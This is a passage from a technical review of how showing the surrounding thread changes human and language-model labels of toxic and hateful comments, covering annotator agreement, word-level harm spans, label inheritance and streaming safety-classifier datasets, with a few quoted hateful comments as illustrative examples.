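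The effect of context also depends on the available labels. Someone who answers a racist comment with an insult is being rude but is also opposing hate. Seeing the parent comment often changes the label when annotators are judging hate speech, but it doesn't obviously do so when the definition of toxicity is based on rudeness. A separate counter-hate label gives annotators a way to mark such replies. Annotators with only "toxic" and "not toxic" must decide for themselves whether insulting a bigot counts as toxic, and different groups may decide differently.

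There is direct evidence that whether context raises or lowers toxicity ratings depends on who the annotators are. Madhyastha and colleagues had left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning workers label the same 500 comments. With the title and image added, the share labeled toxic rose from 27.4% to 34.8% for left-leaning workers and from 23.4% to 31.0% for centrists, but fell from 10.2% to 4.8% for right-leaning workers. *ModelCitizens* (2025), a dataset of toxicity ratings, found that ratings also vary with whether annotators belong to the group a text is about. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but rated content about Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than members of those groups did. If separate pools of annotators label the comments with and without context, differences in their politics or group membership can look like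 an effect of context.

The procedure can also bias the labels. Pavlopoulos and colleagues used an extra question to make workers read the parent comment, and this question may also have made them more alert to toxicity. The workers without context had no equivalent question.

The evidence that context lowers harm labels is better than the evidence that it raises them. The Twitter experiment used the same tweets and the same pool of workers in both conditions, and found a large fall. The rise on the small Wikipedia set could easily be chance, the rise in hate on Reddit was small and came from separate pools of workers, and the rise for removed comments disappears when only the comment itself is counted. The larger Wikipedia sets are the best evidence for a real rise, which would amount to about nine extra toxic comments per thousand.

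### How many flips are ordinary noise

Some labels would change even if a second group of annotators saw exactly the same thing as the first. Let $q$ be the chance that any one annotator calls a comment harmful. The chance that a majority of three does so is

$$m = 3q^2 - 2q^3$$

and two independent panels will give different labels with probability $2m(1-m)$. For a comment with $q = 0.3$, this is 34%. If 25 of the 250 Wikipedia comments were that ambiguous and the rest were completely clear, simply repeating the labeling would flip eight or nine of them. The experiment found 13 flips.

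A flip rate therefore means little without a baseline from relabeling under the same conditions. The cleanest design would have two independent panels label the comments alone and two more label them in context, so that researchers could compare flips between conditions with flips within each condition. None of the five teams reported such a baseline.

The Twitter data comes closest to showing how often labels change when the context stays the same, because an earlier team had also labeled the tweets without context. Under the earlier labels, 24.1% of the 8,018 tweets were hateful or abusive, compared with 18.4% when Menini and colleagues had them relabeled alone. At least 459 tweets (5.7%) must therefore have changed label. The true number is probably higher, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. The two teams defined abuse differently, so the figure doesn't measure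 noise alone, but 5.7% is a sizable fraction of the 13.3% that changed between Menini and colleagues' rounds without and with context.

As another rough check, if only chance separates the two panels, they should produce about as many upward flips as downward ones. Twitter had roughly 200 upward flips, so chance can explain at most about 400 of the 1,070 changes. The remaining 670 or so, nearly two thirds, must have a cause that pushes labels downward. Context is the most likely one, though workers could also have become stricter in the three months before they labeled the tweets alone. For the 13 flips on Wikipedia, the same reasoning leaves an excess of only five, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

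### Whether labels made in context are the correct ones

Researchers often treat labels made in context as the correct ones. Both Pavlopoulos et al. and Yu et al. tested their classifiers against such labels. But people can ignore the added context or be misled by it, even though it seems natural that more information would help them judge better.

Anuchitanukul and colleagues provide the most direct test. One of the authors read all 1,070 tweets whose label had changed and sorted them by the reason:

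| Reason for the change | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Annotators needed the context to judge the tweet | 55% |
| The label made without context was wrong regardless of the context | 21% |
| The label made in context was wrong regardless of the context | 10% |
| The tweet was unclear either way, so the choice was arbitrary | 14% |

By this count, the in-context label was better for 76% of the changed tweets and worse for 10%, which supports using context. But context was necessary for only a little over half of the changes. The team dropped the arbitrary cases and corrected the wrong in-context labels before using the data in its own experiments.

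Whether a label counts as wrong can depend on who reviews it. A user wrote of the American president, "He's a disgusting excuse for a human." Workers who saw the tweet alone labeled it toxic, but those who saw the thread, in which people were discussing his treatment of women, labeled it not toxic. The author who reviewed it thought that the thread had misled the workers and that the tweet was toxic either way. Others might see it as harsh but legitimate criticism of a politician, in which case the workers who read the thread were right. A single reviewer cannot settle such cases. The review also covered only labels that changed, so it cannot show how often both rounds were wrong.

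The study also examined the tone of the context for 250 of the tweets. When a label changed from toxic to non-toxic, the context was usually neutral (69% of cases), and the tweet often used swear words only for emphasis. When a label changed from non-toxic to toxic, the most common influence was negative context (42%). Some of these changes reflect a better understanding of the tweet, but others may only reflect the tone of the thread.

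### Language models as annotators

Developers increasingly use language models for this labeling, and the models respond to context differently from people. Yue and Vance had seven models label news comments with and without the parent comment, and compared several of them with the human raters on the 10,000-post dataset. When the raters saw only the replies, replies to toxic comments were 2.48 times as likely to be labeled toxic as replies to non-toxic ones. When they also saw the parent, the ratio rose to 3.36. Showing the parent lowered the ratio from 1.46 to 1.24 for Claude Haiku, and for the open models Gemma and Qwen it fell from 1.67 to 1.28 and from 1.70 to 0.98, respectively. The human ratio with the parent is imprecise because only about 120 replies, or 1.2%, were labeled toxic, but the ratio fell for all three models.

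Part of the reason seems to be a contrast effect, in which a toxic reply looks milder next to a toxic parent comment. In the full set of news comments, Haiku flagged 68% of toxic replies to toxic comments and 65% of toxic replies to civil ones when given only the replies. With the parent included, it flagged 69% and 73%, and Qwen flagged 17% and 27%.

Showing Haiku the parent comment also made it over-flag deep replies more. The share of replies it labeled toxic rose faster with depth than the share in the human labels, by 1.29 percentage points per level when it saw replies alone and by 1.59 points when it also saw the parent.

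Relabeling noise is easy to measure with models. When Yue and Vance ran Haiku again on about 60,000 comments with the same prompt, 2.4% of its labels changed. A developer who finds that adding the parent comment changes 5% of a model's labels can subtract a known amount of noise from that figure. None of the human experiments allow this.

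## Whether annotators agree more when they see more

Context can change a label without improving it. One sign of improvement would be closer agreement between annotators. If a comment is ambiguous only because the thread is missing, annotators should agree more when they see the thread. In the best experiment on this question, agreement increased, but only slightly.

### The YouTube experiment

Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak (2022), in *Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech annotation*, had the same ten people label the same 10,759 YouTube comments with and without the surrounding thread. The comments came from 100 threads of 10 to 200 comments under videos about COVID-19. The annotators were master's students in Slovenia who had each already labeled about 20,000 English comments. They chose among four labels of increasing severity: acceptable, inappropriate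 (vulgar), offensive, and violent (inciting physical violence).

In the first round, the annotators read whole threads and labeled every comment. Two weeks later, they labeled single comments from many different threads in random order. Two people labeled each comment in each round, and nobody labeled the same comment twice. The team ran the in-context round first so that any improvement from practice would benefit the round without context.

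The team then calculated each annotator's alpha with the other nine. Alpha was 3.5 points (0.035) higher in context on average, and higher for eight of the ten annotators (p = 0.014). Both exceptions were among the three smallest differences, which makes the result stronger than the eight-to-two split alone, since ten coin tosses come out at least that uneven 11% of the time. The p-value is probably still a bit too low, because each disagreement between two annotators lowers both of their alphas, so the ten alphas are not independent.

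The choice of annotator affected agreement much more than context did. In each round, the most and least agreeing annotators differed in alpha by about 0.2, nearly six times the average gain from context.

The gain was clearer for replies (eight of ten annotators, p = 0.014) than for top-level comments (seven of ten, p = 0.084). This makes sense, because a reply depends more on what came before it, but a difference of one annotator is weak evidence that the effects differ. Replies were also harder to label in general, with lower agreement than top-level comments in 15 of 20 comparisons across the two rounds. Brevity doesn't explain this, since replies were longer on average.

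Context also led annotators to apply harm labels more often. They chose "acceptable" 2.5 percentage points less often than when they saw comments alone. This is better evidence that context can increase harm labels than the Wikipedia and Reddit experiments provide, because the same people worked in both conditions.

The violent label had the largest relative change. The team paired the labels each comment received in context with the labels it received alone. In 62 pairings the comment was labeled violent in context and acceptable alone, and in 23 the reverse was true. Only 52 pairings were violent both times. Both annotators who saw the comment "Good time to disinfect the room with a bomb" in its thread, under a video of the American president meeting members of Congress, called it violent. Both who saw it alone called it acceptable, presumably because they didn't know which room it meant.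 With two labels per round, that comment alone accounts for four of the 62 pairings, so the 62 may come from as few as 16 comments. Context probably does lead annotators to label more comments violent, but the ratio of 62 to 23 is imprecise.

Ljubešić and colleagues noticed that most of these extreme disagreements depended on the topic of the video and the thread as a whole, rather than on the few preceding comments. Annotators who see only the parent comment would often miss that information.

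The team acknowledges that agreement is far from a full measure of label quality. Two people who read an angry thread may both start to see hostility in harmless comments, which would raise their agreement while making their labels worse. Some of the gain in agreement may also come from annotators labeling a larger share of comments harmful when they see context, because chance-corrected agreement tends to rise with prevalence when harm is rare.

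### Why other published figures do not settle the question

Pavlopoulos and colleagues report nearly equal alphas for their large Wikipedia sets, 0.72 without context and 0.70 with it. They calculated these on only 123 texts, and the two sets contained different comments. Toxic comments were so rare in both sets that a random sample of 123 would include only one or two, and alpha would depend almost entirely on a few votes. Even a more balanced sample of 123 texts would be too small to detect a gain of 0.035.

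Yu and colleagues estimated each worker's competence, threw out all labels from the lowest-ranked worker, and repeated this until alpha reached 0.6. The 0.6 is therefore a threshold they set rather than a result. It would be more useful to know how many workers they had to remove with and without the parent comment shown.

Menini and colleagues and Xenos and colleagues give agreement only for the labels made in context, so there is nothing to compare it with. Both also use free-marginal kappa, which runs high when nearly all comments are harmless. The published figures are enough to work out a range for Fleiss' kappa, which accounts for how rare the harmful label is:

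| Labels made in context | Percent agreement | Free-marginal kappa | Implied Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Menini and colleagues, tweets | 85.6% | 0.71 | 0.24 to 0.50 |
| Xenos and colleagues, news comments | 92% | 0.84 | 0.04 to 0.34 |

The ranges are wide because the totals don't show how the votes split on each comment. The range for the news comments also depends on Yue and Vance's figure of 1.2% toxic posts. Still, agreement that looks good in both datasets is mediocre at best after a stricter correction, and it may be lower for the news comments.

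The Contextual Abuse Dataset, a collection of about 25,000 Reddit posts and comments, has been cited with two different kappas. Yu and colleagues call its agreement low and cite 0.267, while *Graphically Speaking* gives 0.583. Both numbers come from the paper that introduced the dataset, *Introducing CAD* (Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), which reports 0.583 as the overall figure. Yu and colleagues mistook the kappa for counter speech, one of six categories, for that of the whole dataset. The overall figure is a little puzzling too, because the table presents it as an average, but the six kappas in the table average 0.51.

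Neither number shows whether context helps, because all the annotators read the preceding thread. Counter speech is the only category that always requires earlier comments under the dataset's definitions, but Vidgen and colleagues attribute its low kappa to its rarity (0.8% of the labels) and to the difficulty of telling whether a comment opposes abuse or quietly supports it.

### Overload and the cost of reading

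More context can also overwhelm annotators. The crowd workers in the Wikipedia study tended to ignore the context when given all the earlier comments, but the students in the YouTube experiment agreed more after reading threads of up to 200 comments.

Besides training, the likely reason is how the teams set up the task. The students labeled each comment as they read, so the context for the fiftieth comment was mostly text they had just labeled. A crowd worker who receives only the fiftieth comment must read the 49 before it to produce one label. Labeling a 100-comment thread in order requires reading 100 comments, while labeling each comment in a separate task that also shows everything before it requires reading 5,050 in total. This helps explain why Ljubešić and colleagues consider the costs of labeling with and without context comparable, while teams that use crowd workers often show only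 the parent comment. To make sure workers read the parent, Yu and colleagues delayed the target comment by up to a few seconds, depending on the parent's length.

Vidgen and colleagues point out that an annotator who reads a thread in order and misses something early will also miss the later comments that depend on it. In their example, one person writes that they want to shoot members of some group and another replies, "Go do it!" An annotator who takes the first comment as a joke will probably label the reply harmless too. One difference in interpretation then produces two disagreements, or more in a long thread.

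There is more direct evidence on the amount of context from outside harm labeling. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, asked crowd workers to rate replies in 40 conversations about movie recommendations. Some workers judged whether the recommended movie was relevant to the user's request. Others judged how useful the reply was, and they also saw what the user said next. The team varied how much of the earlier conversation workers saw:

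| Context shown | Kappa for relevance | Kappa for usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of the earlier conversation | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of the earlier conversation | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Only the user's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Summary by the language model GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Agreement on relevance rose steadily as workers saw more of the conversation, but agreement on usefulness fell when they saw all of it. Siro and colleagues attribute the fall to conflicting evidence. A system might recommend a movie that had already come up, and the user might then say they would watch it. Workers who knew the history had to decide which fact mattered more. Workers agreed most on both questions when the context was a single message, the user's first request. With only 40 conversations, any of these kappas could easily be off by 0.2.

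The study also shows that workers can agree with each other and still be wrong. For usefulness, the labels made with no context and with the full conversation matched for only 15% of replies, while random guessing on the three-point scale would have matched about a third of the time. Workers within each condition agreed fairly well with each other but usually chose different labels from workers in the other condition. The team suspects that workers who saw only the first request also sometimes agreed on the wrong label.

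These workers rated replies more favorably without context, apparently because they had seen nothing that counted against the replies. The YouTube annotators may have chosen "acceptable" more often for the same reason.

### Disagreement when the unit and context stay the same

Annotators often disagree even when the unit and context stay the same. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) relabeled 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training classifiers that detect harmful requests to AI systems. They chose borderline prompts, which their own classifiers rated 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. Six university students read each prompt alone, without its original label. They described what the user wanted and rated the harm on a four-point scale, which the team then reduced to safe or harmful. In the resulting dataset, AIMS, 27.5% of prompts have a different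 label from the original, with about 15% changing from safe to harmful and 12% from harmful to safe.

Ferrao and colleagues attribute the original labels to automated labelers, so this disagreement isn't purely between people. But the students also disagreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.55 on 225 prompts that more than one of them labeled. If safe and harmful labels were about equally common, two students chose different labels for roughly 22% of those prompts.

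These rates apply to hard cases and would be lower on random comments, most of which are obviously harmless. Majority votes would also be steadier than the single judgments behind most AIMS labels. Still, if researchers select borderline items, show annotators more context and find that a quarter of the labels change, nearly all of that change may be ordinary disagreement.

The label changed from safe to harmful for 18.7% of prompts written to hide their purpose, compared with 7.0% of the others. Training a classifier on the students' labels instead of the originals raised its average F1 from 0.800 to 0.811, which suggests that the new labels are slightly better.

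### Missing information and different values

Context can resolve a disagreement only if the annotators lack a fact that the context contains. Annotators who saw the bomb comment alone found it unclear because they didn't know which room the writer meant. But two annotators may disagree about whether an insult to a politician is abuse, and reading earlier comments won't settle that.

The full conversation can also lack facts that annotators need. When Anuchitanukul and colleagues reviewed changed Twitter labels, the tweets that stayed unclear even with the thread mostly came from short exchanges about outside events that a reader could not work out from the conversation.

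Using context can lower agreement, because it gives people more to interpret. Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2024), in *Content Moderation in Online Platforms*, marked the inappropriate words in 209 Reddit comments themselves. Two of them followed the instructions strictly, marking swear words and slurs regardless of context, and had a kappa of 0.805. The third considered whether the writer meant to offend someone, and had kappas of 0.587 and 0.573 with the other two. Much of this gap comes from the third marking longer phrases. When any overlap counted as a match, agreement was 83% between the strict two and 77% with the third.

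Annotators can agree more easily on whether a word is a swear word than on what the writer meant by it. The workers who saw tweets alone relied heavily on profanity, so they could have agreed well with each other while mislabeling a lot of friendly swearing. A drop in agreement after adding context therefore does not necessarily mean the labels have become worse.

Barbarestani and colleagues also sorted their 223 disagreements by cause. About 41% were differences in interpretation, and 43% concerned where the inappropriate phrase began or ended. Difficult language caused 7%, and plain mistakes caused 3%. Among crowd workers, 24 of the 29 serious disagreements were differences in interpretation. More text would probably not have resolved many of these.

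*ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxicity labels made in context, sorts disagreements in a similar way. Besides errors, it separates cases in which different answers were all correct from cases that followed from an earlier disagreement. For example, if two annotators disagree about whether a comment is toxic, they will also disagree about whom it harms. Counting both disagreements makes the annotators look further apart than they are. Even so, Fleiss' kappa for the basic toxicity label was between 0.32 and 0.60, so annotators still disagreed substantially with context available.

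It is not always easy to tell whether annotators disagree because they hold different values or because some of them lack information. *ModelCitizens* uses the term "missed harm" for content that members of a group find harmful and outsiders do not. An outsider may judge the content differently because they have different standards or because they don't know the history of a phrase. A short explanation could fix the second problem, but the rest of the thread often won't contain one.

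Context sometimes makes groups of annotators disagree more. In the experiment by Madhyastha and colleagues with left-leaning and right-leaning workers, adding the post's title and image widened the gap between the two groups' toxicity rates from 17 points to 30, because the groups drew opposite conclusions from the added material.

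## Harm labels on words, sentences and passages

In the experiments so far, annotators labeled whole comments. Other datasets put harm labels on sentences or single words, which shows a moderator where the problem is. But some harm disappears when a message is cut into pieces.

### Sentences from a white supremacist forum

In *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018), de Gibert, Perez and colleagues labeled 10,568 sentences from Stormfront. They counted a sentence as hate if it was a deliberate attack on a specific group, motivated by some aspect of the group's identity. Annotators labeled each sentence with the whole post in view and could call up earlier posts in the thread, so the labels are not judgments of isolated snippets.

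The team then removed 652 sentences with fewer than 3 or more than 50 words, which left 9,916:

| Label | Sentences | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hate | 1,119 | 11.3% |
| No hate | 8,537 | 86.1% |
| Relation | 168 | 1.7% |
| Skip (not English, or nothing to judge) | 92 | 0.9% |

The "relation" label marks sentences that are hateful only in combination. In one post, the writer calls something the most disgusting thing they have seen in the last year, then says a woman seems to have "some African blood in her", and ends with "This is just so wrong." None of the three sentences attacks a group on its own, but together they call African ancestry disgusting, so all three get the relation label.

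Relation sentences make up 13% of the 1,287 sentences labeled either hate or relation. Using only the hate and no-hate labels, as De Gibert and colleagues did in their classifier experiments, therefore leaves out a fair amount of hate. Removing short sentences may also have broken up some of the groups. The middle sentence of another relation example is "That's Great!", which the filter would remove if contractions count as one word.

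Three of the authors measured their agreement on two batches of about 1,000 sentences. They agreed on 91% of sentences in both, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61 before they added the relation label and 0.63 afterwards. If relation sentences were as common in the second batch as they were overall, it contained only about 17 of them, so its kappa is almost no evidence of whether people can agree on that label.

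The labeling tool recorded that annotators opened earlier posts for 22.7% of the hate sentences and 8.0% of the no-hate sentences, usually because they didn't know a slang term or couldn't tell whom an insult was aimed at. That works out to about 27% hate among the sentences they looked up, compared with 10% among the rest. The earlier posts may have revealed hate that the annotators would have missed, or the annotators may have looked things up mainly when they were already suspicious. Asking for a provisional label before showing the earlier posts would have settled this. The annotators also opened earlier posts less often as the work went on, which de Gibert and colleagues attribute to learning, but boredom could also explain it.

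Three classifiers that saw only the sentence reached 70% to 78% accuracy when the team left out sentences that had needed earlier posts to label, and 66% to 73% when it included them. With around 400 test sentences, none of the three drops is convincing alone, but one would expect a drop.

### Highlighting the harmful words

The best-known word-level dataset comes from a competition in SemEval, a series of contests for language software. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (*SemEval-2021 Task 5*, 2021) took 10,629 news comments that a majority of earlier raters had called toxic and asked up to seven crowd workers per comment to highlight the parts that made it toxic. They counted a character as toxic if a majority of the workers had highlighted it.

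Most of the resulting spans are single words, such as "stupid" and "idiot". They are predictable enough that matching words against a list from the training data, without using context, achieved an F1 of 65%, compared with 71% for the winning system.

In *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), three workers labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If the majority chose hateful or offensive, two or three workers highlighted the words that justified the label, though they had not always chosen that label themselves. They highlighted 5.5 words per post on average, and posts in the dataset average 23 words.

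Mathew and colleagues averaged the highlights instead of taking a vote, so a word that two of three workers highlighted gets a value of 0.67. They then used a softmax function to turn the values into weights that add up to 1. A plain softmax gives a word that everyone highlighted only 2.7 times the weight of one that nobody highlighted, so they added a setting that sharpens the contrast. In normal posts, every word gets the same weight.

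It isn't clear whether people agree more about harmful words than about harmful posts. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.49 for the highlighted words in HateXplain and 0.42 for the post labels (Mathew and colleagues reported 0.46 for the labels). In HateBRXplain, a set of Brazilian Instagram comments labeled by two experts, agreement was lower for words (0.62) than for labels (0.75).

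Muscato and colleagues object to majority merging because it discards disagreement between annotators, and they conclude that models generally do better when trained on graded highlights. Their results are mixed. Graded highlights raised the best word-level F1 from 0.65 to 0.68 on HateXplain, but on the Brazilian comments the best F1 was 0.75 with majority highlights and 0.66 with graded ones.

Which words count as harmful also depends heavily on the dataset. In *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023) built one word list from the SemEval highlights and another from HateXplain. On toxic texts from the dataset they were built from, the lists had F1 scores of 60% and 65%. The SemEval list scored 25% on HateXplain, and the HateXplain list scored 14% on SemEval. Part of the reason must be that SemEval covers rudeness in general, while HateXplain covers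 mostly slurs and insults against groups.

Researchers have since extended word-level marking to other languages. *X-MuTeST* (2026) adds highlighted words to hate speech datasets in Hindi, Telugu and English, and *MUTEX* (2026) marks toxic words in Urdu posts. In most of the Urdu posts, under 30% of the words are marked toxic.

### Toxic texts with no toxic words

Annotators often judge a text toxic but fail to agree on a single toxic word in it. How often this happens varies widely. The table includes ToxicSpans, which Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022) introduced in *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions*. Much the same team created the earlier SemEval task.

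| | SemEval-2021 | ToxicSpans | HateXplain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People highlighting each text | 2 to 7 | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Agreement on highlights | Kappa of 0.61 on 35 posts, above 0.55 on larger samples | Kappa of 0.48 on 87 posts | Alpha of 0.49 |
| Toxic texts with no majority highlight | 6% of training posts, 20% of test posts | About 45% | About 3% |

The 6% is 485 of 7,939 posts, as reported in *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021). HateXplain's low figure is easy to explain, because Mathew and colleagues found their posts by searching for words on hate speech lists, so nearly every post has an obvious word to highlight. The posts can hardly explain the gap between the other two datasets, 6% and 45%, because the datasets overlap and both draw on the same archive of news comments. Differences in the raters, or in how their votes were handled, probably account for most of the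 gap.

Schouten and colleagues suggest that a toxic post may have no toxic span either because the annotators disagreed about which words were toxic or because they agreed that no particular words were. Such disagreement must be common. One SemEval test post with no toxic span reads "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove." If one annotator highlights "despicable", a second "piece of trash" and a third nothing, no character gets a majority, even though two of the three found something toxic.

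The instructions add another source of confusion. In both SemEval and ToxicSpans, workers were supposed to highlight nothing if either none or all of the comment was toxic. They ticked a box to show which they meant, but the merged spans are empty either way, so a developer who trains on the merged spans alone will treat the two cases as the same.

Many of the ToxicSpans posts without a marked span may not seem toxic to new raters. Five new raters examined 87 posts that at least half of the original raters had called toxic, and a majority found only 51 of them toxic. If the other 41% is typical of the dataset, it would account for about 4,500 of the roughly 5,000 posts without a span. A sample of 87 is too small to show how many of the remaining 500 or so are toxic without containing toxic words, but the 45% of posts without a span is clearly not a measure of how often harm can't be located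 in particular words.

A post can be hostile even when no single word in it explains why. In one ToxicSpans example, the writer is tired of people from Portland "moving to California and ruining the culture" and asks when it will stop. The claim as a whole is hostile, and highlighting "ruining" would not explain this, since the same word could describe damage to a carpet. Pavlopoulos and colleagues also give the example of a sarcastic post that indirectly claims people of some origin are inferior.

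A system that looks only for toxic words will miss this kind of harm, just as the any-part rule misses the Stormfront relation sentences. The SemEval systems erred in the opposite direction and tended to highlight something in every post. Any highlight in a post with no labeled spans scored zero, so a system that always highlighted something could score at most 80% on the test set.

### Label inheritance

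Labeling sentences or words by hand is slow. Pavlopoulos and colleagues estimate that highlighting costs about three times as much as labeling whole posts. A cheaper alternative is label inheritance, also called SimpleMIL, which gives every sentence its document's label.

Suppose a developer has 100 harmful AI replies that explain how to break into an email account and 100 harmless replies, many of which are refusals. Three kinds of sentence appear in them:

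| Sentence | In harmful replies | In harmless replies | Share inheriting "harmful" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Sure, I can help with that." | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| "Please respect other people's privacy." | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Instructions for breaking into the account | 100 | 0 | 100% |

Inheritance labels 200 sentences harmful, and 100 of those labels are false positives. If a classifier trained on these labels gives each kind of sentence its most common label, it will correctly pass all the requests to respect privacy, which removes 20 false positives. But it will also flag "Sure, I can help with that" everywhere, including the 40 times it appears in a harmless reply, so it ends up with 120 false positives. More data of the same kind won't help, because that opening line is more common in harmful replies.

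Giving each sentence its document's label works better if developers first discard sentences without a telling word. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) gave each sentence in a product review the review's rating and kept only sentences with the kind of words a sentiment classifier relies on. A manual check of 500 found that 484 (97%) had the right label. The paper prepared toxic comments in the same way, but the 97% comes from reviews, where a sentence with a positive word in a five-star review is very likely to be positive. In a toxic comment, a harmless sentence can easily contain a swear word, and the filter removes any harmful sentence that has no keyword. Projecting document labels onto sentences was also one of the main sources of wrong labels in *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026), a study of text difficulty.

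### Labels for stopping an AI reply partway through

Developers of AI systems have a newer reason to want harm labels on small units of text. A chatbot shows its reply as it writes, so a classifier that checks only the finished reply either delays it or lets the user read harmful text first. A classifier that can stop a reply midway needs training data showing where the harm is.

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built such a dataset, FineHarm, in *From Judgment to Interference*. It has about 29,000 prompts and replies. The reply labels came from an existing dataset, WildGuard, and from a majority vote of three automated moderation services. A language model, not a person, then split each reply into sentences and marked each sentence as harmful or harmless. Finally, a rule automatically marked every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful, and all other words as harmless.

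The team had first tried two other methods for labeling words. One compared how likely each word was under a safety-trained model and an uncensored one, and the other asked a language model to delete words until the reply became harmless. They checked the results of both by hand and found neither reasonable. The grammar rule also produced the most accurate classifier in a test, but they scored the classifier only on whole replies. The word labels are therefore useful for training, but they may not be correct.

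The language model marked 46% of the sentences in harmful replies as harmful. In one example, a user asks for a sorted list of numbers, a poem about the ocean, steps for hacking someone's email and a breakfast recipe. The reply provides all four, but only the hacking steps are harmful. Label inheritance, which gives every sentence the label of the whole reply, would have counted the poem and the breakfast recipe as harmful too. It would have done the same to all the sentences the model didn't mark as harmful, about 146,000 of the 270,000 in the harmful replies.

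Li and colleagues kept a reply only if its labels were consistent, meaning that a harmful reply had at least one harmful sentence and a harmless reply had none. This reduced the harmful replies from 14,064 to 12,837, so about 9% had no sentence that the model labeled harmful. The harmless replies fell by about 45%, from 29,564 to 16,245. Some of the conflicts were probably labeling errors, since the model's instructions were to find "the most harmful and sensitive sentences", which encourages labeling some sentences as harmful even in a harmless reply. Others may have been replies that mention something harmful in order to refuse or warn against it. Either way, the any-part rule holds in FineHarm because the team removed the exceptions, so the dataset can't show how a classifier handles a harmless reply containing a sentence labeled harmful.

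*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) criticizes FineHarm, arguing that harm often depends on how words combine, so a single token (a word or piece of a word) has no stable label of its own. The criticism seems right, since the grammar rule labels "email" and "address" harmful in the hacking steps but harmless in a reply about writing to a landlord.

*FreoStream* (2026) nevertheless uses token labels, which it gets from another guard model, Qwen3Guard-Stream. Its 6,240 training examples also record the first token at which the reply turns unsafe. Labeling with a guard model is cheap and consistent, but a classifier trained on these labels will tend to copy that model's mistakes, including those about where harm begins.

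Two other 2026 datasets label the same reply at several lengths. SingStreamBench, the benchmark in the SingProbe report, labels the first sentence of each reply, then the first two together, and so on, to find where the text becomes unsafe. *SentGuard* (2026) introduces StreamSafe, which has 62,000 full and partial conversations, also cut at the ends of sentences. More of the cuts are around the first unsafe sentence, where a classifier most needs examples. Each item has a safety label, a risk level and the categories of harm involved.

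Labeling progressively longer passages handles sentences that are harmful only in combination. Applied to the Stormfront post about the woman's ancestry, this method would leave the first sentence unflagged and label the passage hateful once it included the full combination, without a relation label. The method works less well when later text makes earlier text harmless. For example, a reply that states a conspiracy theory and then refutes it may look harmful after two sentences but harmless after ten. An annotator who has read only the first two sentences can't tell whether a refutation will follow, and a classifier that has to decide at that point whether to stop the reply lacks the same information.

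## Whether classifiers of online comments gain from seeing the thread

Developers of a comment classifier have to decide both whether the people who label the training data see the thread and whether the classifier receives it as input. Some experiments change both at once, which makes it hard to tell which choice mattered.

Testing either choice also means deciding which labels count as correct. The training labels, the input and the test labels each have two options, which gives eight possible designs. An experiment on the training labels or the input should change only that factor.

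Most teams have used only labels made in context and varied the classifier's input. *Humans Need Context, What About Machines?* (Bourgeade, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this for English and French, *The Role of Context in Detecting the Target of Hate Speech* (Markov and Daelemans, 2022) for Dutch, and *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen, 2026) for English and Danish.

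| Study | Training labels | Classifier's input | Test labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | Snippet or in-context | Target alone or with parent | In-context |
| Menini and colleagues, first model | Snippet | Target alone | Snippet |
| Menini and colleagues, second model | In-context | Target with thread | In-context |
| Xenos and colleagues | Snippet | Target alone or with parent | In-context |
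| Yu and colleagues, Anuchitanukul and colleagues, Bourgeade and colleagues, Markov and Daelemans, Dencker and colleagues | In-context | Target alone or with context | In-context |

### Training on labels made in context

Of these teams, only Pavlopoulos and colleagues varied the training labels while keeping the test labels fixed. They used their two large sets of Wikipedia comments, one for each kind of label. Some of their classifiers were BiLSTMs, an older type of neural network. Others started from BERT, a small language model from Google, and were further trained on labeled examples. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Guessing gets 50%.

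| Classifier | Input | Trained on snippet labels | Trained on in-context labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiLSTM | Target | 56.5% | 56.4% |
| BiLSTM | Target and parent | 56.1% | 58.0% |
| BERT | Target | 75.9% | 73.5% |
| BERT | Target, with a BiLSTM reading the parent | 74.6% | 74.5% |
| BERT | Target and parent joined | 73.3% | 73.5% |

In-context training labels made no consistent difference, but the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. The standard errors run from 1.3 to 3.9 points, and the classifiers had very few toxic comments to learn from. Each training set was 60% of the data and contained about 35 toxic comments with snippet labels or 91 with in-context labels. Each test set had about 30.

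The Twitter labels from Menini and colleagues give a clearer answer, although the team did not run this comparison. Workers labeled 1,472 tweets abusive when they saw them alone and 800 when they saw the thread, and about 600 tweets were in both groups. A classifier that reproduced the snippet labels perfectly would have a precision of 41% and a recall of 75% against the in-context labels, for an F1 of 0.53. BERT trained on the in-context labels scored between 0.55 and 0.57, even with its mistakes. A real classifier trained on snippet labels would also make mistakes and would probably score below 0.53, so in-context training labels seem worth having for tweets.

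### Adding the thread to the input

In the Wikipedia experiment, adding the parent comment to the input made no consistent difference either. The largest gains came from two classifiers that had already been trained on much more data, and neither gain was statistically significant. With the parent joined to the target comment, Perspective, Google's toxicity scoring service, rose from 79.3% to 81.9%, and a BERT model trained on 100,000 news comments rose from 78.1% to 81.7%.

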